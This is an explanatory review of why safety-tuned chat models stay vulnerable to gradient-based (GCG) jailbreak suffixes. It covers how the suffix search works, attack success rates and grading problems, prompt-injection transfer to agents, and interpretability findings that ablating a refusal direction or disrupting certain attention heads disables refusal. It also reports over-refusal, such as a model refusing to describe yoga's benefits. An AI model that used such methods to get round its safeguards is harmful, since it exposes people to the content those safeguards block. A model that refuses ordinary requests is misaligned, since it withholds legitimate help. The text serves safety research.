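# Why safety-tuned chat models remain vulnerable to gradient-based jailbreaks

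## What is a gradient-based jailbreak, and how does a chat model come to refuse?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, wrapping the request in a story, a persona or a false pretext. A gradient-based jailbreak comes from an automated search that uses the model's gradients, numbers that show how a small change in the input would change the output. It is usually an adversarial suffix, a short and mostly unreadable string added after the request. Most of the suffixes researchers have studied come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

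Gradient-based jailbreaks target safety-tuned chat models, which are language models that developers train first on general text and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. There are several competing explanations, involving the model's internal workings, for why a string of near-gibberish can undo that safety training. Evaluating them requires some knowledge of how the model produces a reply, where its refusals come from, what the jailbreak search optimises, and which experiments can show that a part of a network causes a behaviour.

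### Tokens and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take as their starting point:

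$$\Pr(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Pr(w_k\mid w_{<k}).$$

Here $w_k$ is the k-th of the n tokens, and $w_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it, including the part of the reply the model has already produced.

Training on general text (pretraining) produces a base model, which continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that chat-trained models do the same. They have no separate channel for the user, so software turns a conversation into one sequence by wrapping it in a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there.

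The fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply are called chat-template tokens. They are identical for every request. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens, so information in the request can influence that word only if it reaches this position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore focused their measurements on these tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. An adversarial suffix is part of the user's message, so the order is always request, suffix, chat-template tokens, reply.

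### How training produces refusals

Developers teach refusal after pretraining, usually in more than one stage. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model trains on pairs of a prompt and a model answer, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, applied to the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here x is the prompt, y the sample answer, and π the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to each token of that answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states the loss in this form for a mixture of ordinary instruction pairs and harmful prompts paired with refusals. The loss has no term for harm. Training makes the tokens of a refusal more probable after prompts similar to the harmful ones in the data, and which prompts count as similar depends on how the network generalises. For ordinary requests, the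 same paper reports, relying on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, that refusal pairs often need to make up only about 5% of the mixture for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model family of the same name, describes this process. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote a safe answer to each. Their instructions listed styles of question that a person would type, including role play, false premises, misspelling, metaphor and languages other than English. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta's team stopped collecting them and moved to preference training, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

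Preference training teaches a model using comparisons between answers. In Meta's version, annotators wrote risky prompts and picked the safest of several answers the model gave to each. A second network, the reward model, learned from those choices to score answers for safety, and reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. In an example from Meta's report, an earlier version of the model wrote a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, while the version after this stage declined the same request. Meta then added context distillation, in which the model generates answers with a safety instruction in front of the prompt and is trained on those answers with the instruction removed.

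Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without using a reward model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recent recipe. For each harmful prompt, the model generates three answers without being told to refuse and one refusal when explicitly instructed to. If the three uninstructed answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, those two become a training pair, with the refusal preferred. The data must also include harmless task requests, because otherwise short task requests would appear almost only with refusals.

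Leaving out such harmless counterparts can make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), tuning on harmful political prompts alone cut the rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety benchmarks from 26% to 0.1% in the strongest configuration. But the same model's refusal rate on XSTest, a test for refusals of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent safety may have been a readiness to refuse almost anything. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced wrongful refusals on the paper's own test from 33% to 4%, but it also reduced refusals of requests that deserved one from 92% to 88%, so safety tuning has to balance the two kinds of error.

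Because the Olmo models are fully open, researchers can track how refusal develops at each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these stages as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the first two, which it reports contain 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs respectively. The data covers chat and mathematics as well as safety; one safety set, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, but it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, since it may have continued the text in some other way. Supervised fine-tuning on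 the Instruct branch lowered the unsafe-answer rate to 3.0%. Preference tuning raised it, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%.

In this model, nearly all of the refusal behavior came from training on demonstrations, and the later stages, which serve many purposes, slightly reduced it. The checkpoints differ in data as well as method, so the small drop can't be attributed to preference tuning itself.

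Not every current model is trained simply to answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. They object that refusal training makes the decision to answer depend on the prompt's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, gave full technical details on igniting pyrotechnic material when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Under the newer method, the reward for an answer is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An unsafe answer therefore earns nothing however helpful it is, and a refusal earns more if it offers a useful alternative. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious ones about the same.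 Llama 2 and most of the other open models whose internals researchers have studied predate the method, so findings about refusal in those models may not fully carry over to current commercial systems.

### Inside the network

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then adds to it, in two steps:

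$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}=x_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)}=\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{FF}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The index i marks the position and l the layer; the equations leave out some rescaling. The attention step uses the streams at positions 1 to i, while the feed-forward step uses only the stream at position i. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each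 component contributed directly to the score of one token, such as the "Sorry" that opens many refusals.

An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. What one head adds at position i is

$$\mathrm{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\;x_j\,W_V W_O .$$

The attention scores $a_{ij}$ determine where the head reads. The head computes them by comparing a vector derived from position i (the query) with a vector derived from each position j up to and including i (the keys), then scaling the results to add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head writes, meaning which part of the information at position j it extracts and in what form it adds this to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head reads and what it writes are separable questions. A head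 can give a token a high score and still write next to nothing if the vector it takes from there is small, so Ferrando and colleagues warn against inferring influence from the attention scores alone.

Feed-forward layers process each position separately. They are often pictured as a memory in which the first of two matrices detects patterns in the stream and the second adds a vector associated with each detected pattern.

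Because of the restriction j ≤ i, no position can attend to a later one. The tokens of the request come before the suffix, so the residual stream at those positions is identical with or without it. The suffix can change the residual stream only at its own positions, at the chat-template tokens that follow it, and in the reply.

### How the search finds a suffix

GCG needs a numerical target, and "a harmful answer" is not one. Any request has many possible answers, and spelling out one of them would tie the suffix to that request. Zou and colleagues chose instead to make an agreeable opening of the reply more likely, a short phrase that says yes and restates the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to this opening, given the request, the suffix and the template around them:

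$$\mathcal{L}(\text{suffix})=-\log p\,(\text{agreeable opening}\mid \text{request},\ \text{suffix},\ \text{template}).$$

The loss does not include the rest of the reply. The idea, which Zou and colleagues took from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, is that a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to answer.

Minimising this loss is difficult because a program can only change text by replacing whole tokens, whereas it can adjust an image's pixels by tiny amounts in the direction the gradient indicates. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, testing every swap at every position of the suffix would take too many runs of the model. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate roughly how the loss would change if a different token were used at each position, and shortlists the most promising swaps. These estimates are unreliable because the gradient only describes small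 changes, and replacing a token is a larger one. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures the true loss for each, adopts the best and repeats the process.

GCG combined existing techniques. Computer vision researchers had spent a decade studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that drastically alter a network's output. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) had already used gradients to choose token replacements. AutoPrompt considers one position at a time, whereas GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix, and Zou and colleagues credit much of their improvement to this seemingly minor change. As late as 2023, other researchers had reported that automatic search could not reliably break safety-tuned chat models through text. GCG succeeded against several open models, and some of its suffixes also worked on commercial ones.

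The search needs access to the model's weights, because computing the gradient means working backwards from the loss through every layer to the input, using each layer's weights along the way. Companies that sell access over the internet typically return only text, so an outsider can try a suffix found on another model but can't compute the gradient that would improve it. The experiments on mechanism also need the weights, since they read and alter the network's internal values. Most of them used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

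Hand-written jailbreaks don't require access to the model's gradients, and they work through their meaning. A reader can usually see the trick, such as presenting the request as a bedtime story or as research for a novel. A GCG suffix has no evident meaning and leaves the wording of the request unchanged. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, point out that the lack of evident meaning makes these attacks opaque, while the unchanged request makes them convenient to study. Every prompt has the same parts in the same order, so an experimenter can keep the request fixed, change the suffix and compare the results.

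### How researchers test a mechanism

Claims about a model's internals rest on a few techniques, which support conclusions of different strength. Some show only that an internal value correlates with a behaviour. Others show that the behaviour fails without that value (necessity), or that supplying the value is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency).

Difference of means is the simplest. Take a hundred sentences in French and a hundred in English, average the residual stream over each set at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction along which French and English inputs differ. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every chat-template token:

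$$r=\text{mean}(x\mid\text{harmful})-\text{mean}(x\mid\text{harmless}).$$

This is only a correlation. The harmful instructions came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general instruction set, so the two groups could also differ in style or topic, and the subtraction would include those differences. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires intervening on it.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation to see what stops working. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter sets the output of one feed-forward layer to zero, or to its average over many texts, and runs the sentence again. If "Rome" disappears, the layer was necessary for some part of the task, but the result doesn't show which part. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model's internal values also encode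 that the sentence is English and that it states a fact, and damage to any of these could spoil the answer. Zero ablation has the further problem that later layers may never receive such a value in normal operation; *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, treats it as abnormal by construction. Directional ablation is narrower and deletes only the component of the residual stream x along one direction r. It replaces x with $x-\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}x$, where $\hat r$ is r scaled to length one. The opposite operation adds r to the stream, which tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behavior. Work on the refusal direction, a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, uses both operations.

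Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions while leaving the model's components in place. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) devised it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the scaling step. This made the attention weight exactly zero, so the later position could not receive information directly from the earlier one at the chosen layers. In GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Since attention is the only route between positions, this is good evidence that the information travels directly from the name to the last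 position at those layers. A weak effect would be harder to interpret, because other positions may have copied the information earlier and the last position could then get it from them.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that layer's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts have the same language and sentence form, so patching rules these out as causes of the change, which is its advantage over ablation.

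The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Noising copies values from a run that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it, to test whether the original values were necessary. Denoising copies values from a run with the behaviour into one without it, to test whether those values are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit to show how the two results can differ. If component C works only when both A and B feed it, disrupting A stops the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back while B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough for C, disrupting A changes nothing, and restoring A brings the behaviour back. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests would find an incomplete circuit, and which one they found would depend on the test they chose.

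Real networks contain arrangements of the second sort. Some attention heads stay inactive until another head fails, then take over part of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the replacement made up about 70% of the lost effect. Removing a component can therefore understate its importance. Experiments can also overstate importance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a single direction can change a model's output even when the model does not normally rely on that direction for the task, for instance by activating an otherwise dormant component.

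Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates the parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that encode the fact that the answer must be a country. Likewise, comparing a harmful request with and without a suffix can show what the suffix changed, but not any part of the refusal process that runs identically in both cases.

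## How often do these attacks succeed on current models?

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. Published rates for GCG range from about 4% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from how hard the experimenters searched and how they graded the replies.

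### Open models

The usual reference point is HarmBench (2024), a collection of harmful requests with its own trained grader. Arditi and colleagues list its results for GCG run separately on each request. The attack succeeded on 34.5% of requests with Llama-2 7B, 28.0% with the 13B version and 36.0% with the 70B version, so the largest model was no more resistant than the smallest. It succeeded far more often on Alibaba's Qwen models, at 79.5% for the 7B version and 83.5% for the 14B. With no attack, the Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of requests, and the Qwen models to 7.0% and 9.5%.

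These figures assume that each model runs with its default system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but an attacker who has the weights can leave it out. Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of doing so on a different attack, which edits the weights. Omitting the prompt raised the attack's success rate from 22.6% to 79.9% on Llama-2 7B but barely changed it on Qwen 7B.

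Fewer figures are available for newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open models and used GPT-4o to grade the results. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack. They may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from different developers and only the largest writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team also kept the searches short to save compute. On requests for harmful code, the success rate with GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%, possibly because a model that checks its own reasoning for harm has more trouble detecting it in a program.

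Other evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that, within the DeepSeek family, attacks of all kinds generally succeeded more often on the larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a single GCG suffix used for all requests produced almost no harmful output from Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which had average harm scores of 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.28. In an earlier test on the original Qwen 14B, however, a shared suffix succeeded on 75.5% of HarmBench requests. Qwen's safety training may have improved between the two generations, or the later search may have been weaker. The two tests also used different requests and graders.

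Reasoning models have also been vulnerable, and the size of their advantage over other models is uncertain. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found an average attack success rate of 42.5% for reasoning models and 45.5% for their non-reasoning counterparts. These averages cover 35 kinds of attack, so they are weak evidence about optimised suffixes. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) applied GCG to models trained to reason about safety and found that the final answer could stay safe even when the attack had disrupted the reasoning.

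Measured success depends heavily on how the search is run, as results for Llama-2 7B, which many teams have attacked, show. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG rates for this model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with GCG, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.2% on the same requests, using a version of the search that used less compute. Software errors also add to the spread. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which documents a toolbox for such experiments, reports that correcting mistakes in how existing tools handle tokens raised measured success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack.

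| Model | GCG success rate | Grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B / 13B / 70B | 34.5% / 28.0% / 36.0% | HarmBench classifier | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen 7B / 14B | 79.5% / 83.5% | HarmBench classifier | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama-2 7B | 23.7% to 88% | varies | *Sockpuppetting* |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues |
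| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.2% | human | Wan and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.0% | human | Wan and colleagues |

A high attack success rate proves that a model is vulnerable if the grading is sound, but a low rate is weaker evidence that a model is robust, because a longer or better-implemented search might have succeeded more often. The 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B is therefore best read as a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed.

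### Closed models

Outsiders can't produce a figure for a closed model comparable with those in the table, because they don't have its gradients. They have to use suffixes transferred from open models, or methods that need only its replies.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried both routes on a related problem, prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. The agent may have no reason to refuse the action, so the results don't measure the strength of refusal training.

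The team used GCG to optimise injections on Qwen3-4B and kept only those that worked on that model. These injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, with injections optimised over many tasks at once succeeding 7.7% of the time. The injections transferred far better within the Qwen family, succeeding about 22% of the time on a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, nearly sixty times the size of Qwen3-4B. Because the test excluded injections that had failed on Qwen3-4B, an attacker starting from scratch would succeed less often than these figures suggest.

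Attacks that queried the target model worked better than attacks transferred from other models. Hofer and colleagues used a second language model to write an injection, read the target's response and revise the injection. This method succeeded in 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, but with four independent attempts, at least one succeeded on 30% of the tasks. The same model can therefore seem much safer when success is reported per attempt rather than per task.

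The same experiments cast doubt on how much the gradient contributes. On Qwen3-4B, GCG did about as well with random proposals (roughly 33%) as with gradient-guided ones (25%). This may not hold for jailbreaks, but a model that resists GCG because its gradients are uninformative could still be vulnerable to a search that doesn't use them.

### How the grader changes the rate

Hofer and colleagues could use software to check whether an email had been sent. Measuring jailbreak success requires judging whether a piece of text is harmful, and researchers usually automate that judgment.

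Refusal matching, the method that takes the least compute, searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A trained judge is a language model that reads the reply, and usually the request too, and scores the content.

Tan and colleagues graded their results both ways. For Llama-3.2-1B, refusal matching counted about 69% of replies as successes, while GPT-4o counted about 40%. At least 29% of the replies must therefore have contained none of the listed phrases and also nothing that GPT-4o considered harmful. Two papers could report these different success rates for the same replies. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 93.3% by refusal matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o.

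Wan and colleagues describe one reply in that gap in which the model agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives a recipe for a sauce. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 8B wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The shared suffix that failed on Qwen2.5-14B and 32B did get the models to comply, but with text about Marvel characters or fitness tips, which refusal matching would probably have counted as a success.

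Phrase matching can also make the opposite error and count a harmful answer as a refusal. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", and either one is enough to mark an answer as a refusal. The method did not work on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning seldom contains the stock phrases, so Tan and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4o alone.

Wan and colleagues applied eight graders to the same 1,040 GCG replies, half from Llama-2 7B and half from Llama-3 8B, to see how much the graders disagreed. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successes. Refusal matching counted 68 replies as successes, including 41 of the 48 and 27 that the researcher had rejected. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, missed 3 successes and wrongly added 20. The HarmBench classifier, which produced the 2024 figures above, was too strict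 on these replies, missing 21 successes and wrongly adding 6. Many of the successes it missed were fake news or fake reviews.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, Llama-2 and Llama-3 were about equally vulnerable, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes the newer model look safer, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes the newer model look more dangerous. The tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human had not, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool processes the reply without the request, and a mention of a bomb in a refusal was apparently enough for the tool to flag it.

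GPT-4o matched the human labels most closely when it was given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. When a judge scores harm on a scale instead, the success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one GPT-4o prompt that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or above counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels are not an absolute standard, because one person assigned them using one definition of harm.

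*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of trained judges, finding that they did only slightly better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Its human annotators rated more than 6,000 replies from four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, under several attacks including GCG. For Llama-3.1-8B's replies under GCG, one judge had a 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

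*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures graders' performance only on doubtful cases, because its annotators saw only replies that another automated judge had already scored as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. Doubtful cases can still determine the success rate. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the 112 on which they split contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

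The paper's proposed remedy is to multiply a reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{true successes flagged}}{\text{all replies flagged}}.$$

For refusal matching in the data of Wan and colleagues, this gives 6.5% × 41/68, or 3.9%, compared with the human rate of 4.6%. The correction removes false alarms but can't add back the successes that the grader missed, and someone has to label a sample by hand to find the precision.

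### Which successes researchers get to study

Researchers need successful jailbreaks to explain how they work, but these can be scarce on well-defended models. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) started with about 10,000 attack samples, made with GCG and several other methods, including some that produce readable text. They kept a request and its attacked version only if the model refused the first and answered the second. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B (about 3.8% of the samples) and 176 for Llama-3 8B (about 1.8%).

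The filter is sensible, since requests that the model answers without an attack can't be used to study how attacks defeat refusal. But the remaining pairs are not a random sample of attacks, because they tend to favor requests that the model was already close to answering and the attack methods that worked best on that model. A mechanism found in all 378 pairs may explain how those attacks succeeded without explaining why thousands of others failed. Because the pairs also mix several attack methods, an average over them may not describe GCG suffixes.

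Grading errors also distort the sample, especially when successes are rare. In the data of Wan and colleagues, 27 of the 68 replies that refusal matching flagged as successes, or 40%, were false alarms. If the attack had succeeded on 35% of requests, the same error rates would have made only about 6% of the flagged replies false alarms. So a researcher who uses a crude grader to collect "successful jailbreaks" from a robust model could end up largely studying how a suffix makes a model talk about something else.

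Ben-Tov and colleagues had far more material because they worked mainly with the small Gemma2-2B. They combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and sampled 1,000 successes for one of their main experiments. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with a classifier trained for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Scores of 0.65 and above counted as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything between as borderline. Separating out the borderline replies distinguishes success from failure more clearly, but a harmless reply still counts as a success if the classifier gives it a high score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a StrongREJECT classifier with a lower threshold of 0.5 to choose replies for its annotators, who judged many of them harmless.

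Researchers need successful attacks to analyze, and this also influences which models they study. Yin and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to Llama-3-70B, but so few attacks succeeded that they treated the results as supplementary.

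## Which parts of the model produce a refusal?

To explain how a suffix stops a model from refusing, researchers need to know how the model refuses without one. The best-supported finding is that a single direction in the residual stream can switch refusal on or off in many open models. Researchers know much less about which components write that direction and how a harmful word in the request leads to an apology at the start of the reply.

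### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests gives one candidate for each combination of layer and chat-template token, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. For each model, they tested the candidates on a small separate set of requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least.

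They then tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by removing it from the residual stream at every layer and token position and giving the models 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused fewer and wrote harmful answers. To test whether the direction was also sufficient, they added it at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

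An intervention could also stop refusals by damaging the model, so Arditi and colleagues checked whether removing the direction hurt general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without the direction and 79.9% with it. Most other scores also barely changed, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (in Yi 34B, from 55.4% to 51.9%). TruthfulQA's questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse, so this drop may be part of the same loss of refusal.

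The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does when researchers manipulate it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name. The yoga reply seems to be evidence for danger, but a model trained on refusals that mention danger might cite it whatever triggered the refusal. Arditi and colleagues also present their result as proof that such a direction exists, and don't claim to have found the best one.

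### Attention heads

Work on the components began before the single-direction result. In *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), Arditi and Obeso applied activation patching to Llama-2 7B, using 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". Half of the requests named a harmful object, such as a bomb, and half a harmless one, such as a pie. They measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" as the next word minus its score for "Sure".

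A signal at a chat-template token just after the request can trigger a refusal. In one experiment, the residual stream at that token was copied from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless request about pies. When this was done in the early to middle layers, the model refused. It still processed the request as one about pies, but it called a pie a "harmful or illegal item". Most of the signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying the outputs of six heads made the model warn about pies with illegal ingredients, and doubling their contribution made it refuse.

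These six heads could induce refusal, but they were not necessary for it. When Arditi and Obeso disabled the heads on harmful requests, or replaced their outputs with those from harmless runs, the model still refused strongly, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce refusal. Subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream did suppress refusal, perhaps because subtraction can also cancel the same signal from other components.

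Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, reported a much larger effect from single heads in the same model. They disrupted each head in turn and measured how far this shifted the model's output probabilities on a harmful request. Disrupting the head that caused the largest shift for each request raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 7B, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama-2. Most of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 heads had a negligible effect.

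The size of the effect depends on what "disrupting" a head means. The 64% comes from flattening its attention, so that the head gives equal weight to every token it can read:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{i}\quad\text{for } j\le i .$$

A flattened head can no longer select which tokens to read, but it still writes something to the residual stream. The team also tried shrinking a head's output to almost nothing. When they chose one head for a whole set of requests, flattening raised the rate of harmful answers by about 60 percentage points, while shrinking the output changed it by about 1 point. The two methods also selected mostly different heads.

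Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract safety-relevant information from the request, and that other components may compensate when a head stops contributing. But the flattening itself may disrupt refusal, because a flattened head outputs an average over all the tokens, which later layers would rarely receive in normal operation. General test scores fell only slightly, so the model had not broken down completely. Still, the experiment is better evidence that interfering with these heads can stop refusal than that refusal normally depends on them.

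A third approach measures what each component writes and leaves the model intact. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, calculated how much each component c adds directly to the score of a refusing word compared with an agreeing one:

$$\text{refusal score}(c)=c(x)\cdot w_{\text{Sorry}}-c(x)\cdot w_{\text{Sure}} .$$

Here c(x) is the vector the component writes, and each w is the vector the output matrix uses to score that word. In Llama-2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. The layer-21 head's output corresponded to "sorry" and fragments of similar words on harmful requests, and to greetings such as "Hi" and "welcome" on harmless ones, so this head may help choose the opening of the reply in both cases.

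The refusal score leaves out a head's indirect effects through later components, so it favours heads near the output. It also can't show whether the model would still refuse if the head were removed.

| Study of Llama-2 7B | Method | Location of the main heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and Obeso | Copy outputs from a harmful run | Layers 5 to 10 | Six heads can induce refusal, but the model refuses without them |
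| Zhou and colleagues | Flatten attention | Layer 2 | Disrupting one head stops many refusals |
| He and colleagues | Measure direct contribution to the first word | Layer 21 | One head writes apologetic words; no removal test |

These results are compatible, because heads in different layers could perform different steps. An early head might detect the harmful word, middle heads might carry that information to the template tokens, and a late head might use it to produce "Sorry". But the three studies did not test whether the heads they identified pass information to one another. Not every model appears to have a critical head. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that disabling any single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal unchanged, and found no compact circuit in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, though it did not test feed-forward layers.

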